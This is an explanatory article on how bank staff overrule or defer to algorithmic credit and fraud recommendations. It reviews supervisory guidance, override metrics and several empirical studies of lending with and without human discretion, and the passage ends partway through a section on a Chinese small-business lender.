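# How bank staff overrule or defer to algorithmic credit and fraud recommendations

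## How banks divide decisions between models and staff

Banks use software to estimate which applicants will repay a loan and which payments are likely to be fraudulent. The software may be a statistical model fitted to the records of past customers or a list of if-then rules that managers wrote. It recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend and at what price, or whether to treat a payment as suspicious. Banks carry out many of these recommendations automatically. For the rest, an employee looks at the case and makes the final decision. This arrangement is known as a human in the loop, and the law in some places requires it.

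Discretion, the freedom staff have to depart from a recommendation, can make decisions better or worse. An employee may have information the software lacks, but may also be tired, prejudiced or earning a bonus on every loan. Researchers have tried to find out whether and when discretion helps. Much of their evidence comes from related businesses, such as suppliers that sell on credit, microlenders and online lenders, so it matters whose staff they studied.

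### A loan application

How much of the work goes to staff depends on the type of loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its handbook for examiners, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), lists four results of an automated process for retail loans: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic, which managers prefer because it is cheap. Recommended approvals and declines generally go to staff, who usually do some manual review of secured loans as well.

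*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) maps who does what in German consumer lending, for loans of up to about one million euros. The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lending institutions. The others came from places such as debt-counselling services, the credit bureau Schufa and the financial supervisor BaFin. The researchers did not measure how often staff override recommendations or how the loans turned out, so the study cannot show whether the people involved decide well.

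In one reported case, a couple applies for a loan. The man has accepted a severance payment from his employer because he is about to retire. His pension starts in ten months, and the severance money easily covers the gap.

At the branch, a front-desk adviser helps the couple fill in the application. The bank's system then combines an internal rating, based on income, spending and account history, with an external credit score, and shows the adviser a green, yellow or red light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the application, and red means reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the adviser passes the file to a risk analyst, who weighs further criteria and decides largely independently of the system. Lenders call this second review the "four-eyes" principle. The interviewees said the systems follow rules that management sets and don't use machine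 learning.

The couple's problem starts with the application form, before any light comes on. The form has fields for income, and the man currently has no income, so the rules can only produce a negative result. Züger and colleagues heard of a similar problem with parents on parental leave, who got their home loan because a colleague told the adviser to do everything manually. When someone applies online through a form with no free-text box, no adviser is there to notice that the fields do not fit the applicant's situation.

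Writers on lending distinguish between hard information, which is easy to record as data, such as income or repayment history, and soft information, which is difficult to record, such as an impression of a borrower's plans. In the severance case, the severance payment and the pension start date were both hard information, with paperwork to prove them, but the form had no field for it. People often tell stories like this to defend soft information and human judgement, though a bank could handle the next such couple by adding a field. When staff say that no system could supply what they contribute, they may likewise be describing information that the form could include.

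Staff can also change the outcome without an override when they enter an applicant's data. For example, an adviser who reminds one applicant to include a second income but doesn't help another has affected the score in a way that override reports don't record. The OCC's handbook on discrimination, *Fair Lending*, tells examiners to find out who collects and classifies the data before scoring, and whether staff help some applicants more than others to improve their figures. It suggests comparing how staff treated two sets of applicants. One is 50 rejected applicants from a group protected by discrimination law, with scores just below the pass mark, and the other is 50 approved applicants from a comparison group, with scores just above it.

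Sources differ on how free the adviser is once the light is on. Züger and colleagues write that front-desk employees, and especially risk analysts, have a mandate to overwrite recommendations. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a later summary from HIIG, the institute where most of them work, says that front-desk staff have no decision-making authority where the data are clear and decide only in exceptional cases that need an individual solution. Practice probably differs between banks. In both accounts, the analyst who gets the yellow cases holds most of the discretion.

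Analysts use that discretion to reject applications as well as to save them from rejection. One adviser complained to Züger et al. about credit department staff who turn down a sound customer because the bank once had a default in the same industry. A financial researcher recalled a lender's representative saying at a conference that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling. Such a refusal would rest entirely on soft information, though the account is second-hand and the researcher thought the practice was more common with property loans.

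Several daily users of these systems called them AI, while managers explained that they were fixed rules. HIIG warns that staff who do not understand the system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Automation bias is following a model's output when available evidence shows it is wrong, as when an adviser has the severance letter on the desk but rejects the couple because the light is red. Algorithm aversion is giving a model's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst sets aside a reliable score because of one remembered default. These terms do not fit every acceptance or override, since someone who accepts a good recommendation with no reason to doubt it is not biased.

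### A flagged payment

Fraud models also produce scores, but the employee's work is different. Suppose a customer who mostly pays local bills sends 4,000 euros at two in the morning to an account they have never paid before. The model scores the payment above the bank's threshold, so the system holds the money and adds an alert to an analyst's queue. The analyst checks the account history, the device and the recipient, and may call the customer, before releasing the payment, blocking it or passing the case to a specialist. In money-laundering work, the payment has often already gone through, and staff decide whether to investigate the customer further and report to the authorities.

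When fraud analysts close an alert as harmless, they override the model that flagged it. Most alerts turn out to be false, so closing them is routine and agreeing with the model takes extra work. In lending, by contrast, the easiest option for a busy employee is to follow the model's recommendation when it is clear. A high override rate in a fraud team therefore may not be a sign of independent judgment.

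A flag is a reason to investigate. When the flag is a fraud alert on a consumer's credit report, US law requires the lender to verify the person's identity by specified methods and forbids it to refuse credit merely because the alert is there. *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) explains this rule to examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks.

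### Kinds of override and how banks count them

That chapter, whose text dates from March 2007, also defines the standard words for overrides. A low-side override approves an applicant the model would reject, and a high-side override rejects an applicant the model would approve. The names come from the cut-off score, below which the bank does not normally lend. The OCC's fair-lending handbook applies the same words to price. A high-side override charges the borrower more than the bank's policy implies, and a low-side override charges less. So an employee can accept the model's "approve" and still depart from its recommendation on loan terms.

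The FDIC also sorts overrides by reason. An informational override rests on facts that the score did not include, such as the severance payment. A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for a type of application. An intuitional override rests on judgement instead of the score, such as the bad gut feeling. The analyst who avoids an industry after one default could be following a bank rule or a personal one, and it may not be clear from the file which. The OCC tells examiners to be wary when "other" or "miscellaneous" is often the recorded reason.

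The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) notes that some banks set a band of scores around the cut-off and send every applicant inside it to a reviewer. Others use two scores and review applicants who pass one but fail the other. These manual decisions, like those under the German yellow light, are not overrides, because staff have no clear recommendation to depart from. A fair evaluation compares them with the decisions the model would have produced if the bank had set it to approve or decline every application.

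Overrides proper are measured by three rates. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 700 score above the cut-off and 300 below. If staff refuse 35 of the 700, the high-side rate is 5%. If they approve 30 of the 300, the low-side rate is 10%. The overall rate is 65 out of 1,000, or 6.5%. The overall rate alone would not show that staff were twice as likely to approve an applicant below the cut-off as to refuse one above it.

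Supervisors worry about rates at both extremes. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score", although it allows for a temporary rise while staff learn to trust a new system. The underwriting chapter also lists very few or no exceptions to lending policy as a warning sign. The OCC explains that a policy nobody ever needs to break may be too vague or too liberal to restrain anyone. A policy exception breaks the bank's written lending standards, while an override departs from a model, so one can occur without the other. The concern still applies in part to overrides, because a rate near zero could mean either that the model is excellent or that staff have stopped reading the files.

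### What an override has to achieve

The override rate alone is a poor guide to whether staff improve decisions, because the same rate can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 850 of 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and staff override 100 of its recommendations, a rate of 10%. Each override either corrects an error or creates one. If 60 correct an error and 40 create one, the number of correct decisions rises to 850 + 60 − 40 = 870. If only 15 correct an error and 85 create one, it falls to 780.

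In general, let N be the number of overrides and q the share that correct an error. Staff add Nq right answers and take away N(1 − q), so the net gain is

N(2q − 1).

When both kinds of error cost the same, overriding helps if q, the share of overrides that are correct, is above one half and hurts if it is below. The number of overrides, N, affects only the size of the gain or loss. A cautious team that makes 20 overrides, all correct, also ends with 870 correct decisions, at an override rate of 2%.

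A q of one half is a demanding threshold because the model is wrong on only 15% of cases. Staff who chose their 100 cases at random would correct about 15 errors but introduce about 85, reducing the number of correct decisions from 850 to about 780. To improve on the model, they must find a group of cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, over three times its usual error rate. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, they must find cases where it fails at more than ten times its usual rate. As the model improves, fewer cases are worth overriding, and employees have a greater need for a definite reason to think that a particular case is one of them.

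Lending errors do not cost the same, though. Say a repaid loan earns the bank 300 and a default loses 4,700. If p is the probability that the applicant repays, approval is worth

300p − 4,700(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p exceeds 4,700 / 5,000, or 94%. A low-side override pays only when repayment is more than 94% likely. One default uses up the profit on almost 16 good loans.

This can reverse the result of the simple count. Suppose staff approve 100 applicants whom the model would have rejected, and 90 repay. By the count, q is 0.9 and staff have added a net 80 right answers, but the bank has earned 27,000 on the loans that were repaid and lost 47,000 on the rest. Now suppose staff refuse 100 applicants whom the model would have approved, of whom 10 would have defaulted. They were wrong about 90 people but saved the bank a net 20,000. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers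 who are wrongly refused.

The 94% break-even depends on the loan's terms, so staff can also consider changing them. If collateral cuts the loss on default from 4,700 to 2,700 and the profit stays at 300, the break-even falls to 2,700 / 3,000, or 90%. An applicant with a 92% chance of repaying, who was a bad risk on the original terms, then becomes an acceptable one.

The OCC considers it sound practice to compare the performance of loans with and without policy exceptions. Banks can make the same comparison for low-side overrides, and it will show whether they are performing disastrously, but it can also mislead. If ordinary loans repay 98% of the time and overridden ones 95%, the overrides look poor by comparison, yet at the original terms each still earns an average of 50. The right benchmark for an override is the break-even repayment rate, because the bank would otherwise have made no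 loan.

### The outcomes nobody sees

All this assumes that someone can tell which overrides were right. For about half of the possibilities nobody can.

| Model recommends | Staff decide | Name | Does the bank learn whether the applicant repays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Agreement | Yes |
| Reject | Approve | Low-side override | Yes |
| Approve | Reject | High-side override | No |
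| Reject | Reject | Agreement | No |

An analyst who turns down a sound customer because of the industry will never get proof that the decision was wrong, and neither will the analyst's manager, because there is no loan to repay. Defaults on low-side overrides, where staff approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off, can be traced to the people who approved them. If a bank judges its staff by the errors it can see, refusing is therefore safer for them. Low-side overrides that are repaid do not show that the cut-off is too strict, because staff chose those applicants for some reason, and the rejects they passed over may be much worse risks.

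Banks discover mistakes more easily in payments than in lending. If an analyst blocks a genuine payment, the customer will soon complain, and if an analyst releases a stolen one, the victim usually will. The exception is a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to make the payment and who confirms by phone that it is genuine. In money laundering, the errors that stay hidden are the cases analysts wrongly clear, whereas in lending they are the applicants wrongly refused. When an analyst wrongly closes a laundering alert, there may be no victim to report it, and the error can go unnoticed for years.

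The gap affects the models as well as the people who judge them, because a lender builds its model from customers it accepted. To correct for this, developers add a sample of rejected applicants and make assumptions about how each would have behaved, a procedure called reject inference. The FDIC describes a typical sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejects. It says that lending to rejected applicants just to improve the model would cost too much. If the assumptions are wrong, the model's 85% figure is wrong too, as is any calculation of what staff added.

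A few lenders have risked losses to learn how applicants they would normally reject repay their debts. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, an undated trade summary, mentions creditors that briefly approved every applicant, giving low limits to those they would otherwise have refused. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending* describes a smaller test, in which a bank mails 1,000 card offers, including 50 to people with two recent 60-day delinquencies whom it would normally exclude. It then compares those 50 with the other 950 for up to 18 months. With only 50 accounts, a single default could change the result. At the break-even rate in the example above, the bank would exactly cover its costs if three of the 50 defaulted, but would make a profit with two defaults and a loss with four.

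Randomised studies provide more reliable evidence. A lender can randomly assign applications either to the model alone or to the model and an employee together. With enough applications, the two groups contain much the same mix of people, so a difference in results comes from the employee. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. The model alone approves 800, of whom 40 default, for a profit of 40,000 at the prices used here. With staff involved, the lender approves 790, of whom 34 default, for a profit of 67,000. The staff therefore add 27,000, less their wages. The lender can calculate this without knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, because they earn it nothing in either group.

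Such a trial doesn't show whether the staff refused the right people. To find out, the lender has to approve some of the refused applicants at random and wait to see whether they repay. Researchers who cannot arrange this sometimes use data from banks that assign applications to loan officers more or less at random. If a lenient officer approves more people than a strict one, the extra loans show how borderline applicants repay. Other researchers give evaluators old loan files whose outcomes the lender already knows. They can then mark every answer right or wrong, but they can study only applicants who had been approved.

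## Experiments that removed or added human judgement: car loans, trade credit and LendingClub

Lenders can find out what their staff contribute by removing them from some decisions but not others. An American car-loan company began doing this in 2013. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) used its records in *Rise of the Machines* to compare an algorithm with human underwriters, the employees who judge a borrower's risk and set loan terms.

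### Car loans with and without underwriters

The company buys loans from more than 4,000 car dealers across 40 states. When a customer wants credit, the dealer sends the application to several lenders at once, and interested lenders bid for the loan. In a 2020 draft, Jansen and colleagues put the number of rival bidders at three to ten. The borrowers were subprime, meaning they had poor credit records, and nearly a quarter defaulted.

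The company randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the algorithm or an underwriter. About 2 million applications led to about 140,000 loans. Underwriters did not review the algorithm's decisions, so the experiment compared lending by the algorithm with lending by underwriters and did not test overrides.

Jansen and colleagues measured profit as the present value of what a loan brought in, minus what the lender paid for it, as a share of what the lender paid. The underwriters' loans earned 26.4%, and the algorithm's earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. The algorithm's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative fall of 6.8%, although their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher. Higher rates usually go with more defaults, because the payments are larger and safer borrowers can find cheaper credit elsewhere.

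About 41% of these loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated their remaining payments with a model fitted to older loans. The algorithm also led by 2.5 points among the roughly 18,900 loans that had reached the end of their original term, so the estimates did not produce the result.

The study randomised applications but compared loans, and the algorithm and the underwriters may have bid for different people and won different auctions. This hardly matters to the company, because each side made about half the loans, so the algorithm's higher profit per loan means more money overall, even before counting the wages saved. But the study does not show whether either side refused the right applicants.

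The underwriters used the lender's guidelines as well as their own judgement. According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, these guidelines sorted borrowers into risk tiers and set an interest rate for each tier. A borrower who only just qualified for a tier paid the same rate as one who qualified easily. The algorithm instead used an equation that could give each borrower a slightly different price. Some of its advantage may therefore come from replacing coarse tiers with a finer formula, which a lender could also give to its underwriters.

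### Difficult borrowers and a convenient cut-off

In this experiment, underwriters trailed the algorithm by the most on complicated borrowers. People who defend human review often expect staff to be most useful with these borrowers, because their circumstances do not fit a formula. The algorithm's profit lead was 4.1 points in the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores, against 1.9 in the quarter with the highest. It was widest, at 5.3 points, for borrowers who combined a low score with high debts relative to income. Jansen and colleagues describe the two sides as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans. That slightly overstates the underwriters' performance, since the paper's appendix puts the algorithm 2.6 points ahead even among borrowers with high scores and low debts.

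A loan can be very risky but easy to predict, as when the applicant is almost certain to default. The researchers therefore measured complexity separately from risk, as how large an error a model fitted to earlier loans would be expected to make on this one. The algorithm's lead grew with complexity, but it did not clearly grow with default risk once they had controlled for complexity. This fits the explanation that people struggle to weigh many facts at once, and that this harms their judgement most when the facts support different predictions.

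The other explanation is an agency problem, a conflict between the employee's interests and the employer's. According to Jansen and colleagues, the underwriters worked for a monthly commission, which gave them a reason to win auctions even at a price too low for the risk. One of the lender's rules made this behaviour visible. High-risk borrowers needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate if their loan-to-value ratio was above 125%, meaning a loan of more than 12,500 dollars on a car worth 10,000. Just below that ratio, an underwriter could offer a risky borrower an attractive rate and still comply.

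The underwriters' loans bunched just below a loan-to-value ratio of 125%. Jansen and colleagues found that the algorithm's profit lead was 7.5 points for these loans, compared with 2.3 points for loans at slightly different ratios. The difference in default rates within 36 months was also 8 points wider for the loans just below the cut-off. The researchers found no sign that underwriters had overstated the cars' values to get loans under it.

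The incentive to win auctions can explain the bunching, but limited ability cannot easily do so, because a borrower does not suddenly become harder to assess at 124.9%. Away from the cut-off, the two explanations are much harder to tell apart, because a low rate for a risky borrower looks the same in the records whether the underwriter misjudged the risk or wanted the commission.

The auction may also have made human error more expensive than it would be in a bank branch. When several lenders bid, an underwriter is most likely to win the loans whose risk he or she has underestimated, because underestimating risk leads to a lower offer. Overestimating risk costs the lender little, because another lender wins the loan. Jansen and colleagues found that the underwriters' interest rates were slightly less consistent than the algorithm's for borrowers with similar characteristics, so the auction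 probably had some of this effect. A bank whose customers do not collect several offers would lose less from the same inconsistency.

The data run to July 2019 and include no recession. A formula fitted to past borrowers could do badly when conditions change abruptly, and an underwriter might notice the change sooner, but the experiment could not test either possibility. Khoei, who studies why some lenders keep human underwriters, points out that lenders still differ considerably in how much they automate, despite gains like these.

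### How loan officers read a file

The car-loan results show that people did worse than an equation, but not how they used the information they had. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) uses unusually good data for studying this, from a Chinese company that made unsecured loans to small businesses, typically of about 8,000 dollars. The company's computer system assigned borrowers at random to loan officers, who worked at headquarters, could see every recorded fact about the applicant and could also telephone the borrower. Every loan carried nearly the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided how much to lend.

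The study covers 28 officers and more than 30,000 loans made between 2011 and 2015. The lender had no algorithm at the time. Liu later built one to predict repayment, fitting it to part of the data, and estimated the results for the remaining loans if the lender had given larger amounts to borrowers the model rated as safer. Profit would have been at least 38% higher. This estimate comes from a simulation rather than actual lending, but it includes only borrowers who received loans, so it avoids guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved.

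Liu then fitted a separate model to each officer's decisions to learn which recorded facts that officer was responding to. The repayment model had found 147 variables that strongly helped predict repayment, but each officer used only between 25 and 56. The officers also combined variables simply, roughly as if adding up points, whereas the repayment model picked up cases where the meaning of one fact depends on another. For instance, a large unpaid invoice might be harmless for a firm with steady cash flow but dangerous for one without it.

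Officers also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a very poor figure in the accounts, and cut those borrowers' loans by more than the risk justified. Such news does help predict default. It appeared in the files of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not, so it multiplies the odds of default by 28.1 / 15.8, or about 1.8. If one borrower in ten defaults, the odds are 1 to 9, and the bad news raises the probability of default from 10% to about 16.5%. Most of these borrowers would still repay.

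The same alarming figures also helped, however, because they prompted officers to find out more. Liu treated the part of each decision that the recorded facts could not explain as a measure of soft information, such as what an officer had learned on the telephone. This unexplained part could also contain moods and mistakes, but it predicted repayment, which moods and mistakes would not. It was larger after officers had seen something striking in the accounts. Liu's explanation is that calls take effort, and a sudden jump in cash flow gives an officer more reason to call than an unremarkable figure does.

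Officers at this lender therefore added useful information to the file but weighed it poorly. That suggests having staff add information and a model weigh it, though Liu did not test the combination. Staff also appear more valuable when compared with a weak algorithm than with a strong one. VoxEU's *why hire loan officers* describes another lender, where officers decided how much to lend. Compared with an algorithm that used only hard information, the average officer there brought in extra annual profit worth three times their pay, although some officers were unprofitable.

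### Automatic approval for small firms in Peru

*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026), a World Bank working paper, studied 1,883 small and medium-sized businesses that applied for loans at one of Peru's five largest commercial banks in 2012 and 2013. About half of the applicants were women.

The bank was trying out a psychometric test that applicants took on a tablet. It assessed their attitudes, personality, memory and reasoning, and the software turned the answers into a credit score. Applicants above a threshold automatically received a loan offer, with the amount based on the score. Applicants below it went to a loan officer, who visited the business, looked at its ordinary credit score and had more freedom to set the amount.

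Applicants who score one point below such a threshold are much like those who score one point above it, but an officer decides on the first group and the software on the second. Arraiz and colleagues therefore compared men with women just below the threshold, and then just above it, using a method called regression discontinuity. Below the threshold, women were as likely as men to be offered a loan, but they were 18% less likely to take one out, and those who did borrow received 61% less, after adjusting for differences such as the sales and sector of the business. Above the threshold, the researchers found no statistically significant gap between men and women in offers, borrowing or loan size.

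Arraiz and colleagues conclude that the officers offered women worse terms. They infer this from who borrowed and how much, because they did not observe the terms of declined offers. Their main measures also include loans from other lenders within six months, because an approval from this bank tended to attract offers elsewhere. Only 304 of the applicants borrowed from the bank itself. With so few borrowers near the threshold, the researchers could have missed a moderate gap above it.

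Loans above the threshold did not default more often, for men or for women. So the officers' visits, which could have revealed things the test missed, did not visibly improve repayment. But automatic approval does not guarantee equal treatment. This score came from a test of character and ability, whereas a model fitted to a bank's past decisions could reproduce the bias in them. In the car-loan experiment, the algorithm's profit advantage did not vary clearly with the racial make-up of the area around the dealer, but that is only a rough guide to how it treated individual borrowers.

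### A slider for suppliers

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, ran the opposite experiment. They took lenders that already used a model and gave half of them an easier way to depart from it. The lenders were suppliers that sold goods on credit without charging interest, and their main decision was how much each customer could owe.

All 428 suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company that collects payment records from its members. Credit2B's neural network, a type of machine-learning model, predicted whether each customer would pay on time. The company converted the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. The average supplier had over 7,000 customers, so nobody could study each one closely.

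At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider with the model's credit line in the middle, which they could drag towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive". Costello and colleagues explain in the paper's 2019 version that this small change might matter because many suppliers' own rules required a Credit2B report before anyone could approve credit. Moving the slider changed the figure on the report, so staff could now depart from the model and still have the right paperwork. The company also emailed this group, invited them to a webinar and put a banner on their home page, all encouraging them to use what they knew about their customers. The experiment therefore tested encouragement as well as the slider. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

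The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Let T be the average outcome for suppliers with the slider and C the average for those without it. The estimated effect is

(T after − T before) − (C after − C before).

Suppose that before the slider was introduced, lending in both groups differed from the recommended credit line by an average of 51%. Afterwards, the gap is 70% among suppliers with the slider and 52% among the others. The slider group's gap grew by 19 points, but it would probably have grown by 1 point without the slider, so the effect is 18 points. Subtracting the other group's change removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as the Christmas season. The method assumes that both gaps would have changed by the same amount without the slider, which is plausible here because the researchers assigned suppliers to the groups at random and the two groups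 had behaved very similarly beforehand.

Costello and colleagues describe their estimate as an 18% larger increase in deviation from the model, but it is 18 percentage points of the recommended credit line, on top of an average of about 51. For a customer with a recommended line of 100,000 dollars, the average gap between the recommendation and the loan would grow from about 51,000 dollars to about 69,000. Suppliers were already departing from the model a great deal before they had the slider. The group without the slider still used discretion, so the experiment compares suppliers who had some discretion with suppliers who had more.

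Credit2B did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers inferred its use from the difference between the recommended credit line and what the customer owed. A customer who ordered more than usual could produce the same difference, although the differences were no larger among customers with erratic orders.

Total lending did not change noticeably. Suppliers made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. They seem to have acted on things they had heard. They had written comments on 17.9% of the customers for whom they departed most from the model, compared with 6.2% of the rest. One comment in Credit2B's files reads "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Departures were also larger for newer customers, perhaps because suppliers investigate customers before dealing with them, when the model has little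 payment history to use.

### Better payment from obscure firms, worse from contested ones

The researchers report that over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. Their customers' average credit score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale. Extra discretion seems to have helped overall.

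The gain came from very opaque customers, which were private firms with no published accounts and no social media presence. For private firms with a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account, and for listed companies, the researchers could not distinguish the effect on payment from zero. They suggest that the model may already have used the kind of information firms put online, leaving suppliers little to add. Suppliers still knew things about the opaque firms that no database held. The researchers had not registered these comparisons in advance, and the result for firms without social media rests on only 512 monthly observations of suppliers' portfolios, so its size is uncertain.

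Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, extra discretion made credit risk worse. More debts went to collection agencies and more payments were late, although the estimate for late payments was only weakly significant. Suppliers with the slider also won more business. The paper reports that their orders grew by 68% more than the other group's, but the estimate is on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.68 corresponds to almost a doubling. The range of uncertainty runs from about 4% to 270%, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The order data cover each supplier as a whole, so they cannot show that the extra sales came from the contested customers who were paying late.

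If they did, the suppliers may have been right to take the risk. The model only predicted late payment, whereas a supplier also wants to sell goods. Suppose goods that cost 700 to make sell for 1,000. The supplier gains 300 if the customer pays and loses 700 if not, so the sale is worth making when payment is more than 70% likely. The break-even for the bank loan in the earlier example was 94%. An override that would be reckless for a bank can therefore be sensible for a supplier, and it may not be safe for banks to be as generous.

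A bank has other reasons for caution about this trial. Suppliers deal with their customers constantly and see their orders change, which gives them more soft information than most bank staff have. Two months is also very short. In the car-loan experiment, Jansen and colleagues could not detect the extra defaults just below the 125% cut-off after 12 or 18 months, only after 24. Trade credit falls due much sooner, so the comparison is not exact, but a customer who pays within two months can still fail later in the year.

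The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Anna Costello, sat on Credit2B's advisory board and presented the slider to its clients before the launch. Random assignment makes it difficult for this connection to have created the main result, but the researchers had more freedom in choosing which customer groups to compare and how to interpret the comparisons.

### Verification at LendingClub

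The suppliers chose which customers to reconsider, whereas LendingClub, an American platform that connected borrowers with investors, chose some loans for review at random. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses this partly random selection to study what happened when people reviewed loans that an algorithm had already priced, with data from 2007 to 2020.

The platform asked some applicants to verify details such as their income, which allowed for human review. Woo and colleagues matched verified and unverified borrowers whose recorded credit profiles were identical. The algorithm should assign both borrowers in a pair the same interest rate, so the researchers attribute any difference to the review. Verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates. The increases also helped predict who would default, after controlling for the rate the algorithm had assigned.

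Reviewers may have recognised riskier borrowers and charged them more, or the higher rates may have caused the defaults by making the loans harder to repay. To separate these explanations, the researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding that affected interest rates. If the shock changed rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers' risk, any change in defaults that followed would show the effect of the rates themselves. The researchers concluded that the higher rates mainly reflected risk that was already there. The method would fail if the shock also changed who applied, because that could change defaults too.

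A reviewer can also raise a rate out of caution. Suppose a reviewer thinks the right rate for a borrower is equally likely to be anywhere between 12% and 16%. If charging a point too little is as bad as charging a point too much, the best choice is 14%. If charging too little is three times as bad for the reviewer, perhaps because a manager will ask about the loan if it defaults, the best choice is 15%, even though the reviewer's view of the borrower hasn't changed.

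The rate increases help predict who defaults, so part of them probably reflects better screening. They would not help if reviewers were only being cautious and charged every verified borrower the same extra point. Woo and colleagues accept that caution may explain another part, and their account of how reviewers choose a rate includes both. The prediction result does not show how much of the increase each one explains, because reviewers could rank borrowers correctly by risk and still overcharge all of them.

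A more basic problem is that random selection is only one of four reasons for verification listed in LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source*. The others are something in the applicant's credit profile or application, conflicting or unusual information, and suspected fraud. One example is an income that seems high for the applicant's job title. Two people with identical credit profiles could therefore differ in the way that led the company to check one of them. The checked borrower would be more likely to default, and the reviewer would seem to have detected a risk that the company had already suspected before the review. Limiting the comparison to random checks would remove this problem.

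Woo and colleagues argue that reviewers improved on the algorithm by processing the same information differently. But verification can also produce new information, such as proof that an applicant earns less than the form stated. LendingClub may refuse applicants who fail verification, so the verified borrowers in the loan records are those who passed. Any advantage the reviewers had may have come from the documents they requested, not from a better reading of the original file.

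### Why the results are compatible

The car-loan company did better without underwriters, and the suppliers did better with more freedom to depart from a model. Both can be true because the studies compared different things. Jansen and colleagues compared an algorithm working alone with people working without it, while Costello and colleagues compared people who had a model and some discretion with people who had the same model and more discretion.

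In the earlier example, the model is right on 850 of 1,000 cases. If staff working alone are right on 800, replacing them with the model adds 50 correct decisions. The same staff could instead see the model's answers and override 50 of them, in cases where they know something about the customer. If 35 of those overrides correct an error and 15 create one, the total rises to 870. Staff who are less accurate than the model on average can therefore still improve its results, as long as they accept most of its answers.

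Whether staff have 50 such cases depends on what they can learn that the model cannot use, which varied a good deal between the lenders.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What staff could know beyond the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Algorithm alone and underwriters alone | Occasional information from the car dealer |
| Liu | Simulated lending rule and officers alone | Telephone calls to the borrower |
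| Arraiz and colleagues | Automatic offers and officers' decisions | Visits to the business |
| Costello and colleagues | A model with a slider and the same model without one | Regular dealings with the customer |
| Woo and colleagues | The algorithm's prices with and without verification | Documents and answers from the borrower |

Staff who have such information may not use it well. The officers in Peru visited businesses and still lent less to women, with no visible benefit in repayment. The suppliers also knew their contested customers, and accepted more late payment from them, perhaps to win sales. The car-loan underwriters were paid commission. In each case, what staff knew has to be weighed against the other influences on them.

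The closest comparison for a bank depends on the employee's job. An employee who reads the same file as the model and never speaks to the applicant is much like the car-loan underwriters. A business banker who visits a customer's premises every few months and hears about a lost contract before it appears in the accounts is more like the suppliers.

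## A Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers have the final say

At a licensed non-bank lender in Zhejiang, in eastern China, loan officers see a model's recommendation and then make the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the officers' 2024 decisions with the model's recommendations for the same borrowers. The lender's customers are small-business owners, whose average credit limit in the study was about 162,000 yuan (roughly $22,000).

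### Why the officers came back

From 2016 to 2020, loan officers made all the company's lending decisions. In 2021 it handed every decision to a machine-learning model, and for about two and a half years nobody reviewed the model's decisions. In mid-2023 the company hired new loan officers and gave them the final say.

A regulatory cap on interest rates stopped the company from charging risky borrowers enough to cover its expected losses. The model therefore rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. Chen and colleagues do not describe the model as inaccurate.

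Suppose a lender loses 60% of a loan when the borrower defaults and earns 24% when the borrower repays. It breaks even when 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.60), or about 29%, of its loans default. If a cap cuts the earnings to 15%, the break-even rate falls to 20%, and the lender has to refuse everyone whose default risk is between 20% and 29% unless someone can tell which of them are safer than they look. According to conference slides by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), the company also wanted to reach customers for whom soft information might matter more. It therefore brought officers back largely to find good loans among the model's rejections.

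### From the application to the decision

A customer officer, whose job is to bring in applications, helps the applicant complete the form. The model then uses more than 20,000 variables from sources including the central bank's credit registry, purchased data and the applicant's earlier loans from the company. Its report recommends approval or rejection and, in either case, a credit limit, an interest rate and a loan term.

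The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer. The loan officer then decides and files written reasons. One officer wrote that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another wrote that a borrower had a pending lawsuit but was the plaintiff. The borrower's role as plaintiff is hard information, like the severance payment in the German case.

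### What the officers changed

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers set a limit of 161,846 yuan where the model had recommended 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and lent for about 25 months instead of 17. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans.

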